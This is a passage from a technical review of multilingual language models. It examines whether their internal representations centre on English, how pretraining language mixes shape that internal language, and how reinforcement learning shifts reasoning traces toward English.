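The averaging experiment is good evidence against a separate store of concepts for each language. It is weaker evidence against the English-centred view, which Dumas and colleagues didn't set out to test. None of the averaged prompts used English as an input or output language, so the shared representation can't come from English words in the prompts. But a model that turned "Buch", "boek" and 书 into nearly the same state, close to the English word "book", would give the same result, because averaging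 nearly identical states barely changes them. The experiment therefore shows that the languages share a representation, but not whether it resembles any particular language. It also tested only simple concepts, not words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no single English equivalent.

### A shared space that extends beyond language

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* takes its name from a neuroscience theory that one region of the human brain integrates meaning from regions specialized for vision, hearing and so on. The paper proposes that language models develop a comparable shared space. It makes two claims, which bear on different views. The first is that inputs with the same meaning have similar middle-layer states, and the second is that these states lie near words in the model's dominant pretraining language.

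The study compared hidden states for 5,260 English sentences with those for their professional Chinese translations. Sentences were closer to their translations than to unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of Llama-2, Llama-3 and BLOOM, which was trained on a relatively balanced mix of languages. Decoding BLOOM's middle layers with the logit lens showed no clearly dominant language and mostly produced symbols without an obvious meaning. A shared space can therefore exist without English at its centre, at least in a model not trained mostly on English.

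The interventions used a simpler steering method than Schut and colleagues did. The researchers subtracted the state for "Bad" from the state for "Good", or the reverse, and added the result to Llama-3's hidden states as it continued 1,000 Spanish texts. They did the same with "Bueno" and "Malo", then repeated the test on 1,000 Chinese product reviews with the English words and their Chinese equivalents. Steering in English was about as effective as steering in the language of the text, and sometimes more so. It did not consistently reduce fluency, and the differences in fluency between English and same-language steering were smaller than the variation between random seeds.

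The language-neutral view predicts that steering with English works as well as steering with the target language, but Schut and colleagues found an advantage for English. They interpret this as consistent with the equal effectiveness found for sentiment, because English did at least as well as the target language in both cases. However, a text can become more positive in many ways, while Schut and colleagues counted a success only if a particular word appeared. Steering toward a particular word may depend more on how the model chooses words, and English could have an advantage there that it lacks in representing sentiment.

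Other interventions in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* used English words to change how models continued inputs that aren't in any human language. Given "4=1+", Llama models normally continue with 3. The researchers took the difference between the states for "three" and "two" and added it as a vector at the plus sign. When the vector was strong enough, the models wrote "2+1" instead in more than 90% of 846 additions, including the extra 1 needed to keep the equation correct. In another test, a vector built from the words "start" and "end" led Llama-2 to write a Python "range" call with two arguments where the original program had one. This worked in up to 67% of 159 cases.

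These experiments show that the later layers use the part of the state that vectors derived from English words can change, and that this part isn't just left over from training on English. They also weaken one inference from Schut and colleagues' result. Such vectors can steer a sum written in digits, which isn't in any particular language, so their success doesn't by itself show that the state they modify is English.

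### Features shared by three languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Researchers at the company looked for features, which are components that become active for a recognizable property, such as a size or a pair of opposites. They trained a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and mapped which features affected which others. Because the map describes the replacement, they checked it by changing features in the original model.

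The researchers found two sets of features working in parallel. One set represents the request for an opposite and the idea of smallness, which together lead to the idea of largeness. The other tracks the language, for example by activating at an opening quotation mark in a French sentence. The two combine near the output to produce "large" or its equivalent in French or Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to remain in the simplified map for every prompt, so the three computations overlap only partly.

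Lindsey and colleagues gave a model prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in three languages, and separately changed the features for the operation, the word and the language. When they suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the early features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features took effect at about four times their normal strength in all three languages, which suggests a common mechanism, although such strengths do not occur in normal operation.

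A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of paragraphs, the researchers divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. Translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did, mainly in the middle layers. The first and last layers were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two languages with a Latin alphabet.

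This does not necessarily conflict with Schut and colleagues' suggestion that larger models have more language-specific representations, because the two studies measured different things. Schut and colleagues based their suggestion partly on the finding that Gemma-2-27B and Mixtral-8x22B passed more words through English than Llama-3.1-70B did. A larger model could pass fewer words through English because more of its features are language-neutral. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, since Schut and colleagues' models also differ in their training data and Lindsey and colleagues compared only two models.

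English still has a special place in the Claude results, and Lindsey and colleagues describe it as the default output of a multilingual representation. The multilingual features for "large" have stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages. Outputs in other languages depend more on additional features that produce a particular word in a particular language. In the English prompt, the quotation-mark features work partly by suppressing features that would hold back the English word.

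If concepts in the middle layers are shared across languages but have stronger direct connections to English words, the logit lens would decode them as English. This could account for much of the logit lens evidence. It could also explain why Schut and colleagues' models tended to answer in English when given a mixture of two languages.

The evidence comes from a few carefully studied prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Their method also does not explain how the model's attention patterns form, and one important step, from the idea of opposites to the idea of largeness, seems to work by changing those patterns.

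*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the later Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, adds some indirect evidence. It describes the J-space, a small set of internal representations that correspond to words a model is ready to produce. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and parse its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic says that correct grammar and the recall of simple facts do not depend on the J-space. This is at least compatible with the finding that nouns and verbs often pass through English while articles and prepositions rarely do, since a model may produce grammatical words by a more automatic route.

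The J-space is less useful for deciding between the two views because each of its directions corresponds to a single vocabulary token. "France" and 法国, the Chinese word for France, have different directions even if the model represents the country only once. Any method that lists concepts as words will show them in some language, even if the model's representation of them is language-neutral.

### Errors in the conversion to the output language

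Language models often fail to carry a fact from one language to another, which they should be able to do if languages share concepts. For example, a model may be able to name the capital of Canada in English but not in Chinese. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that such failures were frequent. The model might store the fact in only one language, or it might retrieve the fact and then fail to express it.

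In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for where Llama-2-7B and the small BLOOM-560M fail. They built a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, phrased so that the answer comes last, as in "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". They judged complete answers because a wrong answer can start with the correct first token. When asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica), which starts with the same token.

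To see what the models process at each depth, the researchers compared hidden states across two languages for three kinds of question pairs: the same question, questions about the same relation for different countries (the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain), and questions about different relations (the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain). In Llama-2, the states for different relations became much less similar around layer 9, which suggests that the model was then working out what kind of fact the question was about. The states for different countries diverged from layer 12, as the model retrieved the answer. The states for the same question stayed similar until layer 28, then diverged as each adapted to its own language. BLOOM went through the same stages, with retrieval between layers 15 and 19.

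Most of the errors Wang and colleagues examined arose in the last of these stages. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2 answered 多伦多 (Toronto), although the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in its middle layers. On average, when the model answered wrongly, the correct answer still rose in the ranking during the middle layers, as it did for questions the model got right. The wrong answer overtook it only in the final layers.

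The Toronto example is hard to explain as a bad translation, because no translator would render "Ottawa" as 多伦多 (Toronto). The final layers must have either added an association between Canada and Toronto or strengthened one already present in the middle state. Either way, they did more than replace a finished English word with its Chinese equivalent.

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the conversion. For each language they estimated a linear function that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one,

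$$f(h_n) = W h_n + b \approx h_N$$

where $n$ is the earlier layer and $N$ the last. They derived it from questions that the model already answered correctly, 25 for each kind of fact. The function then replaces the last layers. They compared it with three alternatives: translating the question into English and the answer back, decoding the earlier state with the logit lens and translating the resulting word, and fine-tuning the model on the same number of examples. The figures below are average accuracies across languages, in per cent:

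| Method | Llama-2-7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.47 | 43.24 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.08 | 51.67 |
| Translating the question and answer | 53.88 | 28.03 |
| Decoding an earlier layer and translating | 13.93 | 15.68 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.26 | 31.73 |

The shortcut helped both models, which confirms that the last layers were introducing some errors. The evaluation set included the questions used to derive the shortcut, but the original models already answered those correctly, so they can't account for the gain. In Llama-2, though, accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points, which removed only about one error in six. The shortcut started from layer 30, two layers after the states for the two languages begin to diverge, so it bypassed only the end of the conversion. The remaining errors may come from the start of the conversion, from facts the model never learned, or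 from the crudeness of a linear approximation.

Decoding an earlier layer and translating the result scored very low, although this method comes closest to what a model would do if it already had an English answer and only needed to translate it. Wang and colleagues blame the quality of existing translators. But by layer 30 the target-language word was already replacing the English one, and the top token may be only a fragment of a longer name. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the middle layers hold English words.

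### Observations that would separate the two views

The English-centred and language-neutral views both predict that translations have similar states in the middle layers, that the logit lens finds English there in a model trained mostly on English, and that changes computed from English text affect output in other languages. Both are also compatible with mistakes in the last layers, when the model produces words in the target language. The success of averaged states doesn't distinguish between the two views either, because it only rules out separate concepts for each language.

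Schut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from differences in the tasks. Wendler, Dumas and their colleagues mostly studied prompts with a single correct next word, whereas Schut and colleagues let models write sentences that could continue in many ways. A model might also hold several representations of the same concept and use only some of them when it writes. Experiments on translation prompts could then find a language-neutral representation that the model uses little in open-ended writing.

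A fairer comparison of steering vectors would test an English vector against the average of Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors, since averaging across languages improved the concept representations in Llama-2. If the average worked as well as the English vector, the English advantage that Schut and colleagues found would look like a difference in measurement quality. If the English vector still worked better, that would be hard to explain on the language-neutral view.

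Concepts that English doesn't distinguish would provide a more direct test. German uses "Wand" for the wall of a room and "Mauer" for a free-standing wall, and Spanish makes a similar distinction between "pared" and "muro", while English has "wall" for both. Researchers could copy the middle-layer state for "Mauer" from a German prompt into a prompt that asks for a Spanish translation. If the model had reduced the German word to the English one, it should often write "pared" by mistake. If it had kept the distinction, it should write "muro". That result would count against the strong claim that models translate into English words, but it could not rule out a concept space that leans toward English and still keeps distinctions English lacks.

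## How the pretraining language mix sets the internal language

If Llama-2's middle layers favour English because English made up about nine tenths of its pretraining text, a model that learned mainly from Japanese text should favour Japanese. Schut and colleagues describe the space in which models operate as centred on English or on the main pretraining language, which is consistent with this prediction. BLOOM also fits the idea, since its pretraining languages were balanced and it has no clearly dominant latent language.

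The cleanest test would be to pretrain several models that differ only in the languages of their training text. This is very expensive at Llama-2's scale, so most researchers compare finished models, which usually also differ in size, vocabulary and training recipe. These comparisons can show that a model's latent language tends to match its pretraining mix, but not that the mix is the cause. A few groups have trained small models from scratch to test that.

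### Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, which each have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is Llama-2 with further pretraining on mostly Japanese text, while LLM-jp was pretrained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

They applied the logit lens to the same three tasks as Wendler and colleagues (translation, repetition and cloze), using 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so they chose two-character phrases that the two languages write differently, such as 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese for "principle". A phrase may take several tokens. They therefore decoded the first token at a given layer, added it to the prompt, decoded the next one, and multiplied the probabilities:

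$$P^{(j)}(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p^{(j)}(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the tokens of the phrase and $j$ is the layer. The table gives each model's pretraining text and the language that dominated its middle layers when the answer was in Japanese, French or Chinese:

| Model | Pretraining text | Japanese answer | French answer | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
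| Llama-2 | 2,000 billion tokens: 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's text, then 100 billion tokens: 90% Japanese, 10% English | English and Japanese | mostly English, some Japanese | mostly English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens: 50% English, 50% Japanese | mostly Japanese | mostly English | mostly Japanese |

The LLM-jp results are the most informative, because the model, its vocabulary and its training text are the same for all three answer languages. English and Japanese had equal shares of the training text, so share alone can't explain why English dominated for French answers and Japanese for Chinese ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model uses whichever of its two main languages is closer to the language of the answer. But part of the closeness between Japanese and Chinese may come from shared characters. The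 Japanese 原則 and the Chinese 原则 begin with the same character, so an internal state that favours the Chinese word also gives some support to the Japanese one.

Swallow shows that a language's share of all the training text isn't decisive either. The published figures add up to about 92 billion Japanese tokens out of the 2.1 trillion used to train Swallow, or roughly 4%. Yet Japanese was clearly present in its middle layers, which suggests that text seen late in training has more influence than its overall share would imply. English was still stronger than Japanese for French and Chinese answers. Contrary to the similarity rule, Japanese was more probable for French answers than for Chinese ones when Swallow translated between the two languages. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Swallow's training text contained French–Chinese word pairs, but say that this is hard to verify.

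Differences in vocabulary weaken the comparison between models. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, Swallow's 43,176 and LLM-jp's 96,867, and Llama-2 splits the Unicode encoding of many Japanese characters across several tokens. Each extra token multiplies the phrase's probability by another number below 1, so the method may understate the presence of Japanese in Llama-2. Vocabulary differences between models can't explain the difference between French and Chinese answers within LLM-jp.

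The latent language may also affect which facts a model recalls. Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese which month the Japanese school year starts in. The answer is April, but Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. April appeared only in later layers. The wrong answer appeared in a single layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. This is one question from a small set, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

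In a final experiment on how Swallow changes language, Zhong and colleagues used 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms. They subtracted the model's hidden state at layer 26, where English usually ranked first, from its state at layer 40, and averaged the differences. Adding this average vector to the layer-26 states made Japanese tokens rank first. The large changes were in a small number of the vector's 5,120 dimensions. This fits the idea that the model stores meaning and language separately, since a single vector could change the language for many words.

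### Thirteen languages in Aya-23

Cohere designed Aya-23 to be balanced across many languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compares the 8-billion-parameter version with Llama-3.1-8B, for which only about 8% of the pretraining tokens were multilingual, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 with 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary and further pretraining on Chinese. The researchers tracked 13 languages through the models' layers during 54 word-translation tasks.

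The logit lens showed different internal languages in the models as they translated from English to Chinese. In Llama-3.1, English dominated most layers and Chinese emerged only at the end. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese dominated most layers, even though the input was English. In Aya-23, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27. English was the strongest, but they included Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language.

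To compare the models across all the tasks, the researchers measured the area under each language's probability curve and tested whether the areas differed. They report that Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama-3.1 in eight of the 13 languages, but list only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. Aya-23 also differed significantly from Chinese-LLaMA-2 in eight languages, including English. Across the models, the output language mattered more than the input language. Making a language the output significantly changed the probabilities for 12 of the 13 languages, while making it the input did so for seven. This agrees with the LLM-jp results, where the latent language also depended on the answer.

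A balanced mix therefore seems to weaken the English pivot without removing it. Cohere hasn't published Aya-23's pretraining corpus, so it is unclear how balanced the mix was. The researchers acknowledge that some words probably still overlap between Japanese and Chinese, which may account for part of the Japanese that appears before the model outputs Chinese.

The study's analysis of neurons gives less support to the idea that the pretraining mix determines how a model processes language. The study used sentences that mix two languages and measured how much the sets of most active neurons overlapped between language pairs. In all three models, including Chinese-LLaMA-2, the overlap was greater among French-based mixtures than among Chinese-based ones, but the average difference was only 0.004 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second analysis, of the neurons in Aya-23 that best distinguished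 mixed sentences from unmixed ones, the overlap was greater among the Chinese-based mixtures.

### Readings of Qwen models

Many reasoning models, including QwQ, are built on Qwen models. Qwen's developers trained them on large amounts of both English and Chinese text, so their middle layers might favour either language. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports finding no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5 with the logit lens. It gives this result in one sentence, without a figure or numbers, and doesn't specify which of its three Qwen1.5 models was examined. The rest of that analysis uses Mistral-7B, in which English appeared before the output language for Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

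Zhang and colleagues' Mistral experiment shows that later training can strengthen an English phase. They fine-tuned the model to translate 10,000 Swahili and 10,000 Hindi questions into English, without giving it any answers. English then became more prominent in the middle layers, and the model's average accuracy at classifying product reviews rose from 76.9% to 84.6% when it answered in the review's language. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to have less effect. Bayazit and colleagues expected it to push models toward English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data, but they found little systematic difference between base and instruction-tuned versions.

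Among newer Qwen versions, Qian and Scherrer found that Qwen3.5-9B defaults to English, and *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) examined the latent language of Qwen2.5. The paper tests whether models answer better when their latent language stays the same from layer to layer. It compares Qwen2.5, chosen as a model trained mainly on Chinese, with Gemma 3 for English and LLM-jp-3 for Japanese. The test used 2,000 short questions per language on translation and on geography and culture, such as who the prime minister of Japan is. To disturb the latent language, each question was preceded by long passages about the culture and history of Japan or of English- or Chinese-speaking regions. These passages filled between 20% and 100% of the model's maximum input length.

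To measure consistency, the researchers decoded the second half of the layers with the logit lens and used software to identify the language of the tokens. For each language $v$, they calculated

$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_{l \in D_v} w_l \, \mathrm{KL}_{l,l+1}}{\sum_{l \in D_v} w_l}, \qquad w_l = P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v}$$

where $P_{l,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $l$, and $\mathrm{KL}_{l,l+1}$ measures how much the token probabilities change between layer $l$ and the next. $D_v$ contains the layers that are followed by a layer in which some other language ranks first. The model's overall score is the lowest score of any language, and lower means more consistent.

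On questions about culture in Japanese and Chinese, the language with the lowest score in Qwen2.5 was English in 18 of the 20 settings and Chinese in the other two. This points toward English as the internal language, contrary to the remark about Qwen1.5. But Qwen2.5 answered at most 1% of those questions correctly, so the scores come from a model that was failing at the task. The scores and the remark also concern different versions of Qwen and different tasks, so they don't show that the family shifted toward English over time.

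### Consistency of the latent language and accuracy

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* tests the expectation that models with a more consistent latent language answer more accurately. Its score is lower when the latent language is more consistent, so the expected correlation between score and accuracy is negative. The results varied widely. For LLM-jp-3, the correlation was −0.97 on English culture questions preceded by English passages, and between −0.59 and −1.0 on one set of translation questions. For Gemma 3, it was +0.98 on English culture questions with English passages, where accuracy fell from 29% to 12% as the passages grew longer while the score stayed near 0.02. The paper concludes that a consistent latent language isn't always necessary for good performance, because models adapt their representations to the output language near the final layers.

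The data show only that this experiment found no stable relationship. Each correlation is based on five points, one for each passage length, and longer passages can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to language. The score is also an odd measure of consistency because it averages only over the layers where another language leads, so a language that loses the lead at ten layers can score as well as one that loses it at a single layer.

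### Pretraining runs that change only the mix

The comparisons above don't show how much of the difference between models comes from their training text. Swallow is the closest to a controlled case because it started from Llama-2's weights, but it also has a larger vocabulary. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained four models with the same 12-layer architecture and 177.6 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They removed the vocabulary difference by using a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language for all the models. English made up 90% to 20% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages split the rest evenly. A fifth model was trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

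They then used the same kind of interpretable replacement that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude, and measured how multilingual each of its features was. If $p_\ell(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s activity that occurs in language $\ell$, its multilingual score is the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{\ell=1}^{5} p_\ell(f) \log p_\ell(f)$$

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and a feature that is equally active in all five scores 1.

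In every mix, the scores were low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. In the model without English, they peaked in layers 5 and 6, so languages can share a space in the middle layers even when the model was not trained on English text. The four-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained on short stories did not show this pattern, so it may require a deeper model.

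When the English share of the pretraining data more than quadrupled, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose only from 77% to 84%. The non-English languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%. These results fit a language-neutral space that leans toward the dominant language, though the lean seems modest.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space an architectural property rather than a result of language dominance. Their experiment is better evidence against language dominance as the cause than for architecture as the cause, because all the 12-layer models had the same architecture. The multilingual score also doesn't show which language the shared states lie closest to. A feature active in all five languages could still point toward English words, French words or no words at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model trained mostly on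 Arabic would have Arabic as its latent language.

The models still did better in English when each language had an equal share of the training data. Harrasse and colleagues trace part of the gap to the tokenizer. Although it was also trained on balanced data, it often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble before they could process meaning. A language's share of the tokens is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a model can learn from it.

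*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses "pivot language" differently, to mean a language with plenty of training text that helps a model learn related languages with less. The researchers trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages and languages in Cyrillic script, with English, Russian or an even mix of the two as the pivot, and measured how well the models predicted text in the other languages. English and Russian helped about equally while the pivot made up no more than half of the text. At higher shares, which left very little text in the other languages, Russian helped more. English therefore had no special advantage as the dominant language in these runs. Because the researchers measured prediction, their results don't show what happened in the middle layers.

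Comparing a bilingual model with one trained only on English is also difficult because the bilingual model may have learned from less English, more text overall, or the same English documents. *Double Trouble* (2026) controls for each of these. It trains 310-million-parameter models on English and one of eight other languages, from Chinese to Dutch. In one comparison, both models received 1,500 training steps in English, and the bilingual model received another 1,500 in its second language. In another, both received 3,000 steps in total. The study also varies whether the two models learned from the same English documents. It concludes that learning a second language affects how a model represents the shared language, and that the effects depend on the second language. This makes it harder to interpret comparisons of English processing between models with different second languages.

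### How the internal language develops during pretraining

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, is another way to hold the laboratory, tokenizer and architecture constant. Bayazit and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining centred on English, and the more multilingual Apertus-8B from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. At each checkpoint, they estimated the latent language by decoding hidden states and by using their Gaussian mixture model.

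In OLMo-2, the mixture model separated the languages clearly from the earliest checkpoint onward. The decoding method gave clear results only after the first 20–30% of training, and then confidently identified a language other than the prompt's for a slowly growing share of prompts. In Apertus, the results of both methods changed sharply between 20% and 40% of training, after which both gave one language a probability of about 0.9 in the late layers. The two methods rarely agreed on which language dominated at any stage in either model.

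Bayazit and colleagues attribute the OLMo-2 result to the same English bias in decoding that they see in finished models. The checkpoints show when such patterns form, but not how they depend on the language mix, because each model was trained on only one mix. Differences between OLMo-2 and Apertus could also come from anything else their developers did differently.

The same problem affects Bayazit and colleagues' comparison of finished models. Developers rarely publish their full language mixes, so the researchers ranked the models by accuracy on multilingual exam questions. Under the mixture model, when Apertus's hidden states resembled a language other than the prompt's, that language was almost never English. Llama-2's sometimes resembled English and sometimes other languages, and Aya-23's leaned toward English in a limited range of layers. The researchers conclude that how multilingual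 a model is doesn't by itself predict the pattern.

### From the internal language to the reasoning language

A model can share concepts across languages and still be unable to write a long argument in most of them. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, tested this with questions in nine languages, including Chinese, French, Telugu and Swahili. In one setting, En-CoT, the model received the question in one of these languages and reasoned in English. In the other, Target-CoT, it reasoned in the language of the question. Comparing En-CoT with an all-English setting shows how well the model understands the other language, and comparing Target-CoT with En-CoT shows how well it reasons in that language.

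To see what pretraining contributes, they took four backbones and fine-tuned each on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-7B learned from 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B continued from it with over a trillion more tokens, focused on mathematics in English and Chinese. Qwen3-8B learned from 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, and Gemma3-12B from 12 trillion tokens in over 140 languages. The tests were MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the nine languages except in the all-English columns:

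| Backbone | MATH, all English | MATH, reasoning in English | MATH, reasoning in question's language | AIME, all English | AIME, reasoning in English | AIME, reasoning in question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2 | 80.4 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2 | 81.4 | 12.6 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 42.3 | 40.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.6 | 74.4 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 5.1 |

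The extra mathematics stage improved reasoning in English slightly on MATH-500 and by 5.6 points on AIME, but it sharply reduced accuracy when the model reasoned in the language of the question. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 21.2% in French and from 76.2% to 39.8% in Chinese, although the mathematics stage included Chinese text. This is the best-controlled of the comparisons because Qwen2.5-Math continues directly from Qwen2.5. It shows that the stage caused the decline, but not whether the cause was the narrower range of languages or the concentration on mathematics. The Chinese result suggests that including a language in training isn't enough to protect reasoning in it.

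Broad multilingual pretraining was associated with better results whether models reasoned in English or in other languages. On MATH-500 questions in other languages, Qwen3 recovered 95.6% of its all-English accuracy when it reasoned in English and 65.6% when it reasoned in the other languages, compared with 89.1% and 35.8% for Qwen2.5. Qwen3's gains over Qwen2.5 were largest in Latvian and Thai, at about 50 points each, but Chinese fell by 5.6 points. Barua and colleagues warn that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also differ from Qwen2.5 in pretraining, architecture and scale, so they compare percentages of English accuracy recovered instead of raw scores. That measure favours models that are weak in English. Gemma 3 recovered 97.1% when reasoning in English, more than Qwen3, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

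All four models had learned long reasoning only from English examples, so the gap between the two settings reflects the fine-tuning as well as the pretraining. The gap can push a model toward English when training rewards only correct answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B answered non-English questions correctly about two and a half times as often when it reasoned in English as when it reasoned in the language of the question.

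## How reinforcement learning moves reasoning into the dominant language

When a model is more accurate reasoning in English, RLVR can shift its traces toward English, because the training algorithm compares the model's responses with one another.

### How GRPO compares responses

Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has a model write several responses to the same prompt and gives each the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each response did than its group. This quantity is the response's advantage:

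$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ roughly in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_{i,t}$ after the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more probable, and a negative one makes every token less probable.

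Suppose a model writes eight responses to a Ukrainian prompt. It reasons in Ukrainian in six of them and gets two of those right. It reasons in English in the other two and gets both right. Four of the eight answers are correct, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 1/2.

| Responses | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian, correct | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Ukrainian, wrong | 4 | 0 | −1 |
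| English, correct | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The six Ukrainian responses, two correct and four wrong, have an average advantage of (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3, while the English responses, all correct, average +1. A correct response gains as much in Ukrainian as in English, but the four wrong ones lower the probability of Ukrainian opening words and phrases. On the next Ukrainian prompt, the model is therefore a little more likely to start in English, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

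English would gain nothing if the two languages were equally accurate. With three of the six Ukrainian responses correct and one of the two English ones, both averages would be zero. More generally, let $p$ be the share of responses in English, $e$ their accuracy and $u$ the accuracy of the Ukrainian ones. The average English advantage is $(1-p)(e-u)/\sigma$, and weighting it by the share of English responses gives the total push toward English:

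$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(e-u)}{\sigma}$$

This simplification treats the language of a trace as a single choice, but it shows that drift needs both a gap in accuracy and some English responses to start from. It also suggests that drift begins slowly and then speeds up, because for a given gap and standard deviation, the push toward English is about 25 times stronger when half the responses are in English than when 1% are.

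A problem's difficulty affects the size of the advantages through the standard deviation $\sigma$. If only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, so a single correct English response to a hard problem has a large effect. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Some implementations don't divide by $\sigma$, which changes the size of these effects but not their direction.

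*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in Indian languages and found that, in groups of answers containing more than one script, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Most of the difference came from structured-output and workplace tasks, whose graders accept English function names and other machine-readable text. English had an advantage there because of what the graders accepted, whereas in the Ukrainian example its advantage comes from getting more answers right.

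### Cross-lingual collapse

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed this drift during training and named it cross-lingual collapse in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. They translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into Ukrainian and used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, a small Meta model, on the translations. The reward depended only on the answer. The model's traces were mostly in Ukrainian at first, but between steps 100 and 250 the share of Ukrainian words dropped steeply and English replaced them. Accuracy rose sharply in the same period, as expected from the worked example.

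By the end of training, the model's accuracy on Ukrainian test problems had risen by 17.1 points to 70.9%. Only 0.3% of the words in the traces were Ukrainian, and 96.8% were English. Accuracy on English test problems rose by less than one point, to 80.8%, so training mainly improved the model's handling of the Ukrainian versions.

In the main experiments, Park and colleagues trained three small backbones on GSM8K in five languages. GPT-4o made the translations and redid those that scored poorly on an automatic quality measure. To calculate the target-language word ratio, the researchers removed formulas from each trace and sorted the remaining words by script. This method can't tell Ukrainian from Russian, but it easily detects a switch from Ukrainian to English.

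The table shows the percentage of words in the prompt's language before and after training, with the accuracy gain in percentage points in brackets. All figures are for the translated GSM8K test set.

| Prompt language | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8 → 0.3 (+34.3) | 95.5 → 94.1 (+7.4) | 92.3 → 92.9 (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 86.2 → 2.3 (+45.4) | 97.0 → 96.4 (+6.6) | 96.5 → 95.8 (+7.5) |
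| Korean | 93.7 → 14.3 (+39.9) | 90.5 → 82.4 (+14.5) | 96.7 → 94.3 (+3.5) |
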